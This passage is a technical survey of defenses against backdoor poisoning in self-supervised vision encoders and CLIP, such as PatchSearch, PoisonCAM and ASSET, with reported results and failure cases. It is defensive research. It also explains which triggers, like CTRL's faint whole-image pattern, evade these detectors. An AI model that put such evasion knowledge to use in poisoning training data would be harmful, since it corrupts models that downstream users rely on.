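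Neural Cleanse can't run on an encoder alone because it needs a list of labels to try and a loss that measures how close an image is to being classified as each one.

### ABS and activation clustering

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) tests a classifier's neurons one at a time. It feeds the classifier a clean picture, holds the other neurons in the layer fixed and varies the output of the one being tested. If some value raises one label's score far above the rest, and does so for pictures of other classes too, ABS treats the neuron as a candidate for the backdoor. In an example from Liu and colleagues, raising a neuron's output from its normal 20 to 70 lifts the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2. ABS then searches for a pattern that drives the neuron to this value while disturbing its neighbors as little as possible. The final score, REASR, is the share of clean pictures that the classifier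 assigns to the suspect label when the pattern is added.

ABS needs only one picture per label, and Liu and colleagues report detection rates above 90 percent in most settings, across 177 backdoored and 144 clean classifiers. ABS assumes that a single neuron can raise the target label's score, but natural features can raise it too. For some clean CIFAR-10 classifiers, the recovered patterns looked like antlers and made the classifiers label other pictures "deer", with an attack success rate (REASR) of 80 percent. Like Neural Cleanse, ABS needs labels because it measures changes in their scores.

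Activation clustering, described in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), examines the training images. The method trains a classifier on the suspect data and records the output of its last hidden layer for each image. It then groups these outputs by label, reduces their dimensions and uses k-means to split each class into two clusters. Clean classes tend to split into clusters of similar size, while the poisoned images in a poisoned class usually form a smaller cluster of their own. The silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one, measures how clearly the two clusters separate. In the paper's experiments, a score above roughly 0.10 to 0.15 suggested poisoning.

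Clustering defenses assume that a classifier gives poisoned and genuine images the same label for different reasons. For example, if an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign and labels the image "speed limit", the image still produces some stop-sign features. The defense has to sort images by label before splitting each group into two clusters. Without labels, the two clusters might only separate animals from vehicles.

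SSL-Backdoor and CTRL weaken this premise because they poison only images that belong to the target class. The poisoned images have no features of another class, so only the trigger can set them apart from clean ones. Even in a labeled classifier, the trigger may not be enough. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean images don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10 images.

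### Scanning a downstream classifier instead

One workaround is to train a classifier on top of the suspect encoder and scan the classifier. Feng and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 encoder whose backdoor target was an SVHN image of the digit one. Zheng and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 encoders poisoned with SSL-Backdoor or CTRL, with "airplane" as the target. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when its index is above 2, and ABS does so when its score is above 0.88.

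| Backdoor | Downstream task | Neural Cleanse | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit one (Feng and colleagues) | SVHN | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| | STL-10 | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| | GTSRB | 1.49 | 0.36 |
| SSL-Backdoor (Zheng and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| | STL-10 | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| | GTSRB | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| CTRL (Zheng and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 1.52 | 0.52 |
| | STL-10 | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| | GTSRB | 1.16 | 0.37 |

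Both scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, found the digit-one backdoor only on SVHN, the dataset that the target came from. They found SSL-Backdoor only on CIFAR-10, and they never found CTRL. Neural Cleanse isn't fully reliable even on the matching task. In a further test with SVHN as the target task, Feng and colleagues found that it missed one backdoored encoder, while ABS missed none.

Feng and colleagues conclude that a defender has to know the attacker's target and the task it belongs to. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that even this may not be enough. Both scanners missed the SSL-Backdoor encoder on STL-10, even though STL-10 has an airplane class. This may be because the backdoor was weak. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works on more than 99 percent of pictures. SSL-Backdoor's trigger usually works on far fewer, and a pattern that passed 99 percent might have to be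 much larger.

The misses on STL-10 and GTSRB in Feng and colleagues' test are harder to explain. If a frozen encoder gives all triggered pictures nearly the same embedding, any classifier built on it should put most of them in one class, and the scanner should then find a small trigger for that class. The shared embedding may have been so close to a boundary between classes that a small pattern couldn't send nearly all pictures to the same side. Trigger size may also have mattered for Neural Cleanse, since Feng and colleagues' default trigger covers about 10 percent of the picture. But ABS, which Liu and colleagues designed to work for triggers of any size, missed the backdoor too.

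The workaround is also slow. Feng and colleagues spent an hour training the SVHN classifier and five minutes scanning it with Neural Cleanse, and a defender who doesn't know the target task would have to repeat this for every plausible one. When people use CLIP with captions, there is no trained classifier to scan. A defender could treat a fixed list of captions as the labels, but would have to guess which captions to include.

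### Where training puts the poisoned images

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a deeper reason why classifier defenses miss encoder backdoors. They poisoned 1 percent of the training images, all from the target class, with either CTRL's faint pattern or a 5 × 5 pixel patch. They trained the same type of network either with labels or with SimCLR, BYOL or MoCo, and compared where the poisoned images fell in feature space.

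Training with labels requires only that clean and poisoned dog images both get the label "dog". Suppose the last layer scores "dog" by the first of two coordinates. Clean images at (1, 0) and poisoned images at (1, 5) then get the same score, although they are far apart. The network can learn to assign the label from the trigger instead of from the dog in the picture.

Contrastive training has no label to connect the trigger with dogs, so the attack depends on entangling the two in the embedding space. Li and colleagues argue that the poisoned images must keep enough dog features to stay near clean dog images, and enough of the trigger to pull other triggered images close.

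The entanglement measurement used equal numbers of images from each class and treated the poisoned images as an extra class. For each image in a separate set of clean target-class images, it found the *k* nearest neighbors in the embedding space. The entanglement ratio of a class is the average share of these neighbors that belong to it. If three of ten neighbors are poisoned on average, the poisoned images have a ratio of 0.3.

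Poisoned images made up a much larger share of the neighbors in contrastive encoders than in networks trained with labels, where their share was about the same as that of an unrelated class. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31 percent of the neighbors were poisoned, roughly as many as came from the target class. If the neighbors had been spread evenly over the 101 groups, each group would have made up about 1 percent.

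Models also learn the trigger at different speeds under the two kinds of training. With labels, the loss on poisoned images fell to almost zero within a few passes through the data, because a fixed pattern is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a class. In contrastive training, it fell about as fast as the loss on clean images.

Larger patches fail in the same way as an overly strong CTRL pattern, which is further evidence that the encoder needs both kinds of features. With SimCLR, the ASR was 57 percent for a patch 5 pixels wide but 0.1 percent for one 10 pixels wide.

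Li and colleagues trained networks with labels for only 20 passes through the data and contrastive networks for 500, so that both kinds would reach similar accuracy. Some of the difference in geometry could therefore come from the shorter training.

### What still fails when labels are available

Li and colleagues also tested existing defenses on CIFAR-10 with all the labels the defenses needed. Activation clustering still failed on a SimCLR encoder poisoned with CTRL's pattern. The target class had a lower silhouette score than some clean classes, so the method would have flagged the wrong class. Overlapping clusters, rather than missing labels, can explain this failure.

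The table compares four other defenses on networks trained with labels ("supervised") and on contrastive encoders. SCAn, a relative of activation clustering, tests whether the embeddings in a class look like a mixture of two groups. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the training images whose loss falls fastest. STRIP blends an input with other pictures and flags the input if the prediction hardly changes.

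| Defense and measure | Faint pattern, supervised | Faint pattern, contrastive | Patch, supervised | Patch, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, anomaly index | 1.47 | 0.72 | 4.57 | 1.09 |
| SCAn, share detected at 1% false positives | 66.5% | 28.0% | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, share detected when isolating 1% of images | 92.8% | 2.4% | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| STRIP, share detected at 1% false positives | not given | 1.1% | 2.4% | 0.8% |

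Anti-Backdoor Learning shows the sharpest contrast. When it isolated 1 percent of the images on contrastive encoders, it did hardly better than random selection, which would find about 1 percent of the poisoned images. It did clearly better than chance when it isolated 10 percent, catching 56 percent of the images with the faint pattern and 32 percent of those with the patch.

The geometry doesn't explain every failure in the table. SCAn detected the patch almost as often in contrastive encoders as in supervised networks, while STRIP missed it in both. STRIP did better, detecting 30.6 percent, only when the attacker had relabeled images from other classes as the target class. Its failure here may therefore come more from the poisoning of genuine target-class images than from contrastive training.

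Neural Cleanse also has trouble with the faint pattern because it looks for triggers that cover a small area, and this one covers the whole picture. The pattern's index was below the threshold of 2 even in the supervised network, although Li and colleagues describe that result as a success. The mismatch probably explains part of why the downstream scans missed CTRL. The patch is a fairer test, and its index fell from 4.57 in the supervised network to 1.09 in the contrastive one. Li and colleagues suggest that the heavy random alterations used in contrastive training make it hard to recover a stable trigger. They also report a spread of about ±0.5 around the contrastive patch score. With that much variation, the indices of 2.05 and 2.18 in the downstream scans could easily have fallen below the threshold.

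Entanglement also makes a backdoor harder to remove. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, assuming that the backdoor uses separate neurons. In the supervised network, deleting about 240 neurons reduced the ASR to zero with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In contrastive encoders, accuracy and ASR fell together, and stopping the attack required deleting almost all the neurons. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they truncated a SimCLR encoder at different depths and trained a classifier on each version. From the shallowest version to the deepest, accuracy rose from 64.5 to 83.1 percent and ASR from 15.2 to 86.4 percent, so the encoder seems to build trigger and object features together.

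Missing labels and entanglement therefore call for different remedies. Without labels, a defender can't run Neural Cleanse or ABS directly on an encoder and has to guess a suitable downstream task. A trigger search that doesn't use labels avoids this problem. Better labels don't help against entanglement, which hides the separate cluster, fast-falling loss or dedicated neurons that other defenses look for. However, Li and colleagues studied only data poisoning, and their explanation may not apply to the encoder that Feng and colleagues scanned, because an attacker who edits the encoder can choose where it maps triggered images.

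Li and colleagues found that triggered images, even when entangled with clean ones, lie much closer to one another than images of any clean class do. On a scale where the average distance between triggered images was 0, every clean class scored at least 0.56. The entanglement and the closeness would both make sense if the poisoned images form a dense group inside the target class, and a filter could search for that density instead of a gap between clusters.

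## Finding poisoned training images by clustering and patch search

Tejankar and colleagues designed PatchSearch to find groups of poisoned images in an unlabeled pretraining set. The method assumes that a backdoored encoder gives poisoned images similar embeddings because of a small patch, so most of them end up in a few clusters. A clean dog picture belongs in its cluster because of the dog, but a poisoned one would belong in its cluster largely because of a colored square that covers about 5 percent of the picture. Pasting that square on a picture of a ship should move the ship picture to the poisoned picture's cluster.

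SentiNet, an earlier defense for labeled classifiers, also pastes suspicious regions onto other pictures. It checks inputs at test time and needs trusted images to paste the regions onto. PatchSearch works without labels or trusted images, so it uses clusters in place of classes. The defender first pretrains an encoder on the suspect data, and this encoder will probably have a backdoor. The defender uses it only to find the poisoned images, then removes them and pretrains a new encoder on the remaining data.

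### Locating the patch

PatchSearch computes an embedding for every training image and groups the embeddings into 1,000 clusters with k-means. On ImageNet-100, the average cluster has 127 images, so 650 poisoned images would fill about five clusters.

PatchSearch next uses Grad-CAM to find the part of each image that put it in its cluster. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradients of a chosen score, such as a classifier's score for "dog", to make a rough heatmap of the regions that raised that score. An encoder has no score for "dog", so Tejankar and colleagues use the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the center of its cluster.

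The last convolutional layer of a network outputs many small grids of numbers, called feature maps, each of which responds to some kind of pattern. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of map *k* at row *i* and column *j*, let *s* be the score, and let *Z* be the number of cells in a map. Grad-CAM computes a weight for each map and then a heatmap *H*:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad H_{ij}=\max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

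The weight α is how much a small increase in the map's values changes the score, on average. Suppose one map has the value 3 where the trigger is and a weight of 0.5, while another has the value 2 on the dog's head and a weight of 0.1. If both maps are zero elsewhere, the heatmap is 1.5 at the trigger and 0.2 at the head. In a ResNet-18 with the usual 224 × 224 pixel images, the heatmap has only 7 × 7 cells, so a 50-pixel trigger is less than two cells wide.

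PatchSearch cuts out the 60 × 60 pixel window with the highest values in an image's heatmap and treats it as a candidate trigger. It pastes this window on 1,000 other training images, called the flip test set, and counts how many move to the source image's cluster. That count is the source image's poison score. The test images are the ones closest to their own cluster centers, which makes them hard to move to another cluster. Some may be poisoned, but the method doesn't need all of them to be clean.

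A high score doesn't prove that a patch is a trigger. Tejankar and colleagues also scored patches from clean images with a clean BYOL encoder. The strongest patch from a picture of a chime moved 690 test images, and the strongest from a picture of a meerkat moved 356. Some natural patterns therefore influence an encoder nearly as strongly as a planted trigger would, so a defender needs more than one high-scoring patch to conclude that a dataset is poisoned.

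### Searching the clusters

Scoring all 127,000 images would be wasteful when only about 650 are poisoned. PatchSearch instead scores two random images from each cluster and gives the cluster the highest score of any image in it. It then drops the 25 percent of clusters with the lowest scores and repeats the process with the rest until none remain. The number of images it scores is roughly

$$2{,}000\,(1+0.75+0.75^2+\dots)=\frac{2{,}000}{0.25}=8{,}000$$

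or about 6 percent of the dataset. The 20 images with the highest scores go on to the next step.

This shortcut can miss poisoned clusters. If half the images in a cluster are poisoned, two random picks are both clean a quarter of the time, and the search may then drop the cluster permanently. Tejankar and colleagues tested this with "ambulance" as the target, one of the weaker backdoors in their tests. With two images per cluster in each round, 80 percent of the top 20 images were poisoned. With four, it was 95 percent. With eight, it was 100 percent, but the search had to score a quarter of the dataset. When they used only 100 clusters and two images from each, none of the top 20 were poisoned.

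The size of the flip test set also mattered more for the weaker backdoor. With 100 test images instead of 1,000, the share of poisoned images in the top 20 fell to 60 percent for "ambulance" but stayed at 100 percent for "Rottweiler".

### From 20 patches to a filter

Tejankar and colleagues tried scoring every image and removing the highest-ranked ones, but in some cases the ranking mixed many clean images in with the poisoned ones. They therefore use the top 20 patches to train a separate network, the poison classifier, to recognize the trigger directly.

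The training program labels the suspect images "clean". It then pastes one of the 20 patches at a random place and size on a copy of each image and labels the copies "poisoned". Some of the images labeled "clean" are actually poisoned, so the program leaves out the 10 percent with the highest poison scores. It also alters the images heavily and stops training before the classifier can memorize the wrong labels. To decide when to stop, it tests the classifier on the 20 highest-scoring and 20 lowest-scoring images. The defender then averages the predictions of five such classifiers for every training image and removes the images classified as poisoned.

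With a BYOL encoder and 0.5 percent of the images poisoned, this filter had an average recall of 98.0 percent (the share of poisoned images it removed) and an average precision of 58.8 percent (the share of removed images that were poisoned) over ten targets. At these rates, it removes about 637 of 650 poisoned images, leaving 13, and removes about 1,083 images in total (637/0.588). The reported average total is 1,115, which differs slightly because precision and recall vary between targets.

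The filter therefore discards fewer than 500 of about 126,000 clean images, or 0.4 percent. The error rate must be this low because poisoned images are rare. A classifier that found the same 637 poisoned images but wrongly flagged 5 percent of the clean ones would discard more than 6,000 clean images and have a precision of about 9 percent.

### What retraining achieves

The table gives the accuracy of new encoders on triggered images, averaged over ten targets. The last two columns give the ASR before and after filtering. "Never poisoned" is an encoder trained on the original clean dataset.

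| Encoder and share poisoned | Accuracy, backdoored | Accuracy, after PatchSearch | Accuracy, never poisoned | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, 0.5% | 46.9% | 64.5% | 64.6% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| MoCo v3, 1% | 37.7% | 63.7% | 64.7% | 51.2% | 1.5% |
| BYOL, 0.5% | 35.3% | 61.5% | 60.6% | 42.0% | 0.7% |

The MoCo v3 encoders are ViT-B vision transformers, and the BYOL encoder is a ResNet-18. For MoCo v3 with 1 percent poisoning, the paper's abstract gives slightly different accuracies, 38.2 percent for the backdoored encoder and 64.6 percent for the never-poisoned one. Clean accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases.

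At 1 percent, the attacker has poisoned every image of the target class. A filter that removes 99 percent of them leaves the new encoder with almost no pictures of that class. This probably explains part of the remaining ASR, because even without the trigger, the filtered encoder misclassified 43 images as the target class, compared with 19 for a clean encoder. With the trigger, it misclassified 76, so some of the backdoor may also have survived.

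PatchSearch also stopped the attack on the Food101 classifier. It found 99.7 percent of the poisoned food pictures with 54.8 percent precision, and the classifier's false positives fell from 3,127 to 32, close to the clean encoder's level. On CIFAR-10, where Tejankar and colleagues used an 8 × 8 pixel trigger, the poison classifier wasn't necessary because discarding the most suspicious 10 percent of the clusters removed every poisoned image. This is good evidence that the clustering premise holds for this kind of trigger.

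The search took 1.5 hours for the vision transformer, compared with about 16 hours of pretraining. But the defender has to pretrain twice, once to find the poisoned images and once without them, so the whole procedure takes about twice as long as ordinary pretraining. Tejankar and colleagues suggest stopping the first run early, since the backdoor often forms before training ends. A BYOL encoder gave more false positives after 60 passes through the data than after 200 when the target was "Rottweiler", but less than a third as many when it was "ambulance". A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure these false positives and so can't tell when it is safe to stop.

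### Unknown trigger sizes and clean datasets

The 60-pixel window suits a 50-pixel trigger, but a real defender wouldn't know the trigger's size. Tejankar and colleagues suggest trying several window sizes and choosing the one whose poison scores have the highest relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Poisoned images should score far above the rest if the window is well chosen, while most images should get similar scores if it isn't.

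Suppose at one window size eight images score 5 and two score 400. The mean is 84 and the standard deviation is 158, so the standard deviation divided by the mean is 1.88. At a much larger size, every patch covers so much of the test image that eight images score 500 and two score 600. The mean is 520, the standard deviation is 40, and the ratio is 0.08. Dividing by the mean matters because larger windows tend to give higher scores overall. Tejankar and colleagues tried two encoders with two targets each, and in all four cases the window size with the highest ratio also found the most poisoned images.

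With this method of choosing the window, the filter also handled larger triggers. For a trigger 100 pixels wide, which covers a fifth of the picture, false positives fell from 2,482 to 35. When the attacker pasted five copies of the trigger on each poisoned image, covering about a quarter of it, PatchSearch reduced false positives from 1,997 to 42. Repetition doesn't really break the patch premise, because each copy is still a small patch that can move other images.

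A defender usually doesn't know whether a dataset is poisoned. When Tejankar and colleagues ran PatchSearch on clean data, it removed about 6,000 images, or 5 percent of the set, and clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.5 to 69.2 percent. But it removed several times as many images from the clean dataset as from the poisoned ones, probably because PatchSearch always returns 20 top-ranked patches. Without a trigger to find, these patches show ordinary textures and objects, and the poison classifier learns to flag images that contain something similar. The number of removed images therefore doesn't measure how badly a dataset is poisoned.

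### When the backdoor is too weak to find

PatchSearch needs an encoder that has learned the backdoor well, because pasting a trigger on a test image does little if the encoder barely responds to it. With MoCo v2 and ResNet-18, where the average ASR was 14.2 percent, only 52.5 percent of the top 20 images were poisoned, compared with 99.5 percent for BYOL. Shortening the list to the top five didn't help, since only 52 percent of those were poisoned.

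Tejankar and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering the dataset with a MoCo v3 vision transformer, which learns the backdoor more readily, and then training the MoCo v2 encoder on the result. False positives fell from 703 to 37, compared with 35 for a clean encoder. The poisoned images are the same whichever encoder finds them, so a defender can choose the search encoder for its vulnerability. For the same reason, defenses that make the search encoder resist backdoors, such as the image-mixing method i-CutMix, are best used only in the final training run.

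### Hiding regions instead of following gradients

*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that Grad-CAM often highlights the wrong part of a poisoned image. The paper's method, PoisonCAM, keeps most of PatchSearch but finds the candidate patch by hiding parts of the image, on the assumption that a poisoned image belongs to its cluster only while the trigger is visible.

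PoisonCAM makes 256 copies of each image it examines and blacks out a random 60 × 60 pixel window in each. Most windows miss the trigger, so most copies should stay in one cluster. If copy *j* moves to another cluster, its window gets the maximum score of 1. If it stays, the score depends on $d_j$, its distance from the cluster center, compared with the smallest and largest distances among the copies, $d_{\text{min}}$ and $d_{\text{max}}$:

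$$a_j=\frac{d_j-d_{\text{min}}}{d_{\text{max}}-d_{\text{min}}}$$

Each pixel then gets the average score of the windows that cover it. If three windows cover a pixel and score 1, 1 and 0.4, the pixel gets 0.8. A background pixel whose windows score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gets 0.2. The 60 × 60 region with the highest total score is the candidate trigger.

The distances matter because few windows cover the whole trigger. A 60-pixel window fits into a 224-pixel image in 165 × 165 positions, and only 11 × 11 of them cover a given 50-pixel trigger completely. If the program places its windows uniformly at random, about one in 225 will hide the whole trigger, and in roughly a third of the images none will. The search therefore also has to rely on windows that hide only part of the trigger. Qian and colleagues found that adding windows made the search more accurate at first, but the benefit leveled off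 while the running time kept growing. They also tried checkerboard and random patterns within each window, but a solid black square worked best.

PoisonCAM then pastes the candidates on test images, searches the clusters and trains a poison classifier, much as PatchSearch does. Unlike PatchSearch, it counts every test image that changes cluster, whichever cluster it moves to.

Qian and colleagues report that PoisonCAM detects triggers with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 3 percent for PatchSearch. These figures are the share of the 100 highest-scoring patches that were correct for a single target, "Rottweiler", and don't measure how well either method sorts the training set. A patch counts as correct if its window contains any part of the trigger, even just an edge. Qian and colleagues also use two stricter measures. Catch rate is the share of the trigger that lies inside the window, and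 it was close to 100 percent for PoisonCAM's top 20 to 100 patches. Intersection over union is the area shared by the trigger and the window, divided by the total area they cover. It can't exceed 2,500/3,600, or 69 percent, when the trigger is 50 pixels wide and the window is 60.

The remaining mistakes include clean images with patterns that affect the encoder like a trigger, such as pictures of honeycombs, and poisoned images that the poison classifier misses, in which the trigger is unusually large or small. Several copies of a trigger in one image may cause more trouble for PoisonCAM than for PatchSearch. If a window hides one of five copies, the other four should still keep the image in its cluster. Qian and colleagues tested datasets with up to three different triggers for different classes, but they don't report a test with several copies in one image.

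### Conflicting results for PatchSearch

Qian and colleagues also ran PatchSearch, using the official code. They used the same type of encoder, dataset and trigger as Tejankar and colleagues, but got very different results. The table shows averages over ten targets for MoCo v3 with 0.5 percent of the images poisoned.

| Method and source | Recall | Precision | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch, Tejankar and colleagues | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 |
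| PatchSearch, Qian and colleagues | 84.4% | 5.4% | 12,808 |
| PoisonCAM, Qian and colleagues | 98.7% | 49.3% | 1,571 |

PoisonCAM did much better than PatchSearch in Qian and colleagues' rerun, but almost exactly as well as PatchSearch did in its original paper. In the rerun, PatchSearch found only 31.5 percent of the poisoned ambulance images and 53.5 percent of the poisoned pirate ship images. After retraining, the attack success rate averaged 0.7 percent with PoisonCAM and 4.8 percent with PatchSearch, but with PatchSearch it was still 24.5 percent for "laptop".

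The rerun seems to have gone wrong at the candidate patches. For "Rottweiler", only two of the top 20 patches contained any of the trigger. The poison classifier still found 97.1 percent of the poisoned images, but it removed 8,449 images to do so. It had probably learned the trigger from the two good patches and various ordinary textures from the other 18, and flagged images with either. Tejankar and colleagues reported that all of the top 20 images were poisoned for this target, but they counted poisoned images, and a patch from a poisoned image can miss the trigger. This difference in counting might explain some of the gap in the top 20, but not the ninefold gap in precision.

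Tejankar and colleagues had not released their backdoored encoders, so Qian and colleagues had to train their own, and differences between training runs may have affected the results. The good results for PatchSearch depend on details that someone following the published code may fail to reproduce.

A later retest by Chen and colleagues, in *DEFUSE*, also gave poor results at first. They used SimSiam, a pretraining method that, like BYOL, has no negatives, and poisoned 1 percent of the data with SSL-Backdoor. Each defense could remove at most 10 percent of the images. PatchSearch found 23.1 percent of the poisoned images, about twice what random removal of a tenth of the data would find. The ASR after retraining was 58.1 percent, higher than the 51.2 percent without any defense. Adding a classifier trained with 10,000 clean images raised recall to 98.3 percent and lowered the ASR to 0.9 percent.

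Both results come from versions of PatchSearch that differ from the one Tejankar and colleagues designed. Their method trains a poison classifier on the suspect data. The weaker version in the retest apparently has no such classifier, and the stronger version uses trusted images, which the defender they assume doesn't have. Still, both results fit the finding that ranking images by poison score is often too imprecise to use alone. They also suggest that the search can supply useful examples of the trigger even when it misses most of the poisoned images. A defender who can collect 10,000 trusted images should probably use them.

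### Triggers that cover the whole picture

Tejankar and colleagues claim to protect only against patches, and they assume that the trigger is smaller than the objects in the pictures. CTRL's trigger is a faint pattern that covers the whole image. The clustering premise may partly hold for such a trigger. Li and colleagues found that poisoned images overlap with clean ones of the target class, which means many clusters would contain both. PatchSearch can still work in this case because it scores individual images, and the clusters it keeps only have to include some poisoned ones. Removing whole clusters, which worked for the patch on CIFAR-10, would discard many more clean images.

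The assumption that a small patch can hold the trigger is false here. A 60 × 60 pixel window covers 7 percent of a 224 × 224 pixel image, so it contains only a small piece of the pattern. Pasting it on a test image leaves the rest of that image unchanged. Grad-CAM would still highlight some region, most likely part of the object, and the top 20 would probably be as ordinary as in a clean dataset. A patch 200 pixels wide would contain most of the pattern, but it would also replace 80 percent of the test image, so patches from clean images would move test images too. Masking has the same weakness, since blacking out one window leaves most of the pattern visible.

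There is little direct evidence, because Chen and colleagues left CTRL out of their filtering test. They did include BadCLIP, an attack on image-text encoders whose trigger they describe as adversarial noise. PatchSearch found 8.7 percent of the BadCLIP poisoned images, no better than chance, and 17.8 percent with the added classifier. The shape of the trigger can't be the only reason for these low rates, because PatchSearch also did poorly on another CLIP attack that used an ordinary 50-pixel patch and false captions. It found only 11.5 percent of those poisoned images, or 26.9 percent with the classifier.

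Looking at the 20 patches is a useful check. If most of them show the same colored square, the dataset is almost certainly poisoned. If they show unrelated objects and textures, the dataset may be clean, or it may contain a backdoor that the search encoder learned too weakly or a trigger that doesn't fit in a window.

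## Filtering or suppressing poisoned images during pretraining

PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a small patch. A defender who can't assume this can train a detector to learn how poisoned images differ from clean ones, then remove the images it flags. Or they can leave the poisoned images in and change the pretraining so that the encoder doesn't learn the trigger.

### Driving clean and poisoned images apart

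Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, assume only that poisoned images differ statistically from clean ones, whatever the trigger looks like. If clean images never contain the trigger, a perfect detector must exist. For two equally common kinds of image, the lowest possible error rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

The total variation distance (TV) between clean and poisoned images is 0 when they have the same distribution and 1 when their distributions don't overlap. At TV = 1, the best detector makes no errors, but the defender still has to find it. ASSET searches for it using a "base set" of 1,000 clean images, which don't need labels.

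The detector is a new neural network with *k* outputs. Its loss for an image *x* is the variance of these outputs, where $\bar f(x)$ is their mean:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\right)^2$$

The loss is the variance of the outputs, so three outputs of 2, 2 and 2 give a loss of 0, while 6, 0 and 0 give a loss of 8. Training alternates between lowering the loss on a batch from the base set and raising it on a batch from the suspect dataset. These two steps roughly cancel out for clean images in the suspect dataset, because those images resemble the base set. The base set contains no triggers, so nothing offsets the rise for poisoned images, and they should end up with a high loss.

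This simple version has two weaknesses. If few images are poisoned, they have little influence on the batches from the suspect dataset. If the attack takes a long time to learn, the detector also has to train for a long time, so it may memorize which images belong to which set and give every suspect image a high loss. In a test on labeled data with 5 percent of the images poisoned, the simple version flagged only 39 percent of the poisoned images, along with 37 percent of the clean ones.

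ASSET therefore adds a small second network that selects likely poisoned images from each suspect batch. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data and uses its outputs as features, although this model will probably have a backdoor. The defender then trains the small network to output 0 for images from the base set and 1 for images from the suspect batch. Clean images appear in both, so their scores stay between 0 and 1, while poisoned images appear only in the suspect batch and can score close to 1. ASSET selects the images with unusually high scores and raises the main detector's loss only on those. In the labeled test, this increased the share of poisoned images found to 99.5 percent.

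To choose a loss cutoff, ASSET assumes that at most half of the dataset is poisoned. It sets aside the half with the highest losses, fits a normal distribution to the rest, and flags every image whose loss would be extremely unlikely under that distribution. The defender doesn't have to estimate how many images are poisoned.

### Results on unlabeled data

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET on CIFAR-10 with a SimCLR encoder. It detected 96.0 percent of the images with SSL-Backdoor's colored square and 97.4 percent of those with CTRL's pattern. In the CTRL test, where 500 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, ASSET missed 13 poisoned images and discarded about 340 clean ones. After retraining, the ASR was 2.5 percent, compared with 81.4 percent without a defense in one of the paper's tables and 61.4 percent in another.

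Older detectors, adapted to work without labels, did much worse than ASSET. Activation clustering found 36.8 percent of the CTRL images, and Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations between features, found 73.4 percent. Neither found more than 10 percent of the images with the colored square. Both methods look for differences in the features of an existing model, where poisoned and clean images may overlap, whereas ASSET trains a new network to create a difference between them.

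On ImageNet-100 with BYOL, ASSET found 88.6 percent of the images with the colored square, compared with 98.0 percent for PatchSearch in its original tests, although the two papers used different networks. ASSET would leave roughly 75 of 650 poisoned images in the dataset, but its filtering still reduced false positives from 263 to 19 out of about 2,000 test images, compared with 7 for an encoder that was never poisoned. ASSET also found 97.4 percent of the CTRL images, which PatchSearch isn't designed to detect.

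The defender doesn't need to know how many classes the downstream task will have. When Pan and colleagues gave the detector 1,000 outputs on CIFAR-10 instead of 10, it still found 92.6 percent of the CTRL images, but it also removed 2.8 percent of the clean images, or about 1,400.

Like PatchSearch, ASSET requires a full training run on the suspect data before the defender can filter it and train again. The defender must also train the detector, which took about as long as training the classifier in the labeled CIFAR-10 tests. If the dataset contains no poisoned images, ASSET may discard harmless ones, because the small network may still single out the oddest pictures in each batch.

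### Where the clean images come from

Pan and colleagues took their base set from the test set, which they knew was clean and similar to the training data, but someone who collects images from the web can't be sure of either. They also tried worse base sets in an experiment on labeled CIFAR-10 data with 5 percent of the training images poisoned.

| Base set | Poisoned images found |
|---|---|
| 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images | 99.5% |
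| 10 clean CIFAR-10 images | 98.2% |
| 1,000 clean CIFAR-100 images | 98.6% |
| 1,000 clean STL-10 images | 87.3% |
| 1,000 traffic signs from GTSRB | 0% |
| 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 5 of them poisoned | 78.7% |
| 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10 of them poisoned | 0.2% |

The base set can be small, but it has to resemble the training data and be almost free of poison. With traffic signs, ASSET flagged every clean image and none of the poisoned ones. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) reports a similar dependence for methods that repair a finished model, which were much less effective when the clean data came from a different source.

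A defender can't rely on 1,000 images drawn at random from the suspect dataset to be clean. If 0.5 percent of the dataset is poisoned, such a sample will contain five poisoned images on average, and the chance that it contains none is below 1 percent. A random sample of ten images would be entirely clean 95 percent of the time, so using ten might be practical. But the ten images in the table included one from each class, which isn't possible with the 100 classes of ImageNet-100. A single poisoned image would also make up a tenth of the base set.

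Pan and colleagues suggest inspecting the base set by hand or screening it automatically. A person can spot a colored square when checking 1,000 pictures but would probably miss CTRL's pattern. Photographs the defender took, or that come from a source the attacker couldn't reach, are safer, provided they resemble the pretraining data.

*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) presents an automatic screening method for adapting a pretrained encoder to a new task, not for pretraining. The method starts with a few "seed" images that a trained model processes consistently across its layers, then makes the model unlearn them while learning the remaining data. Images that resemble the seeds should have the highest loss, so the method adds them to the clean subset. A poisoned seed could bring in more poisoned images in the same way.

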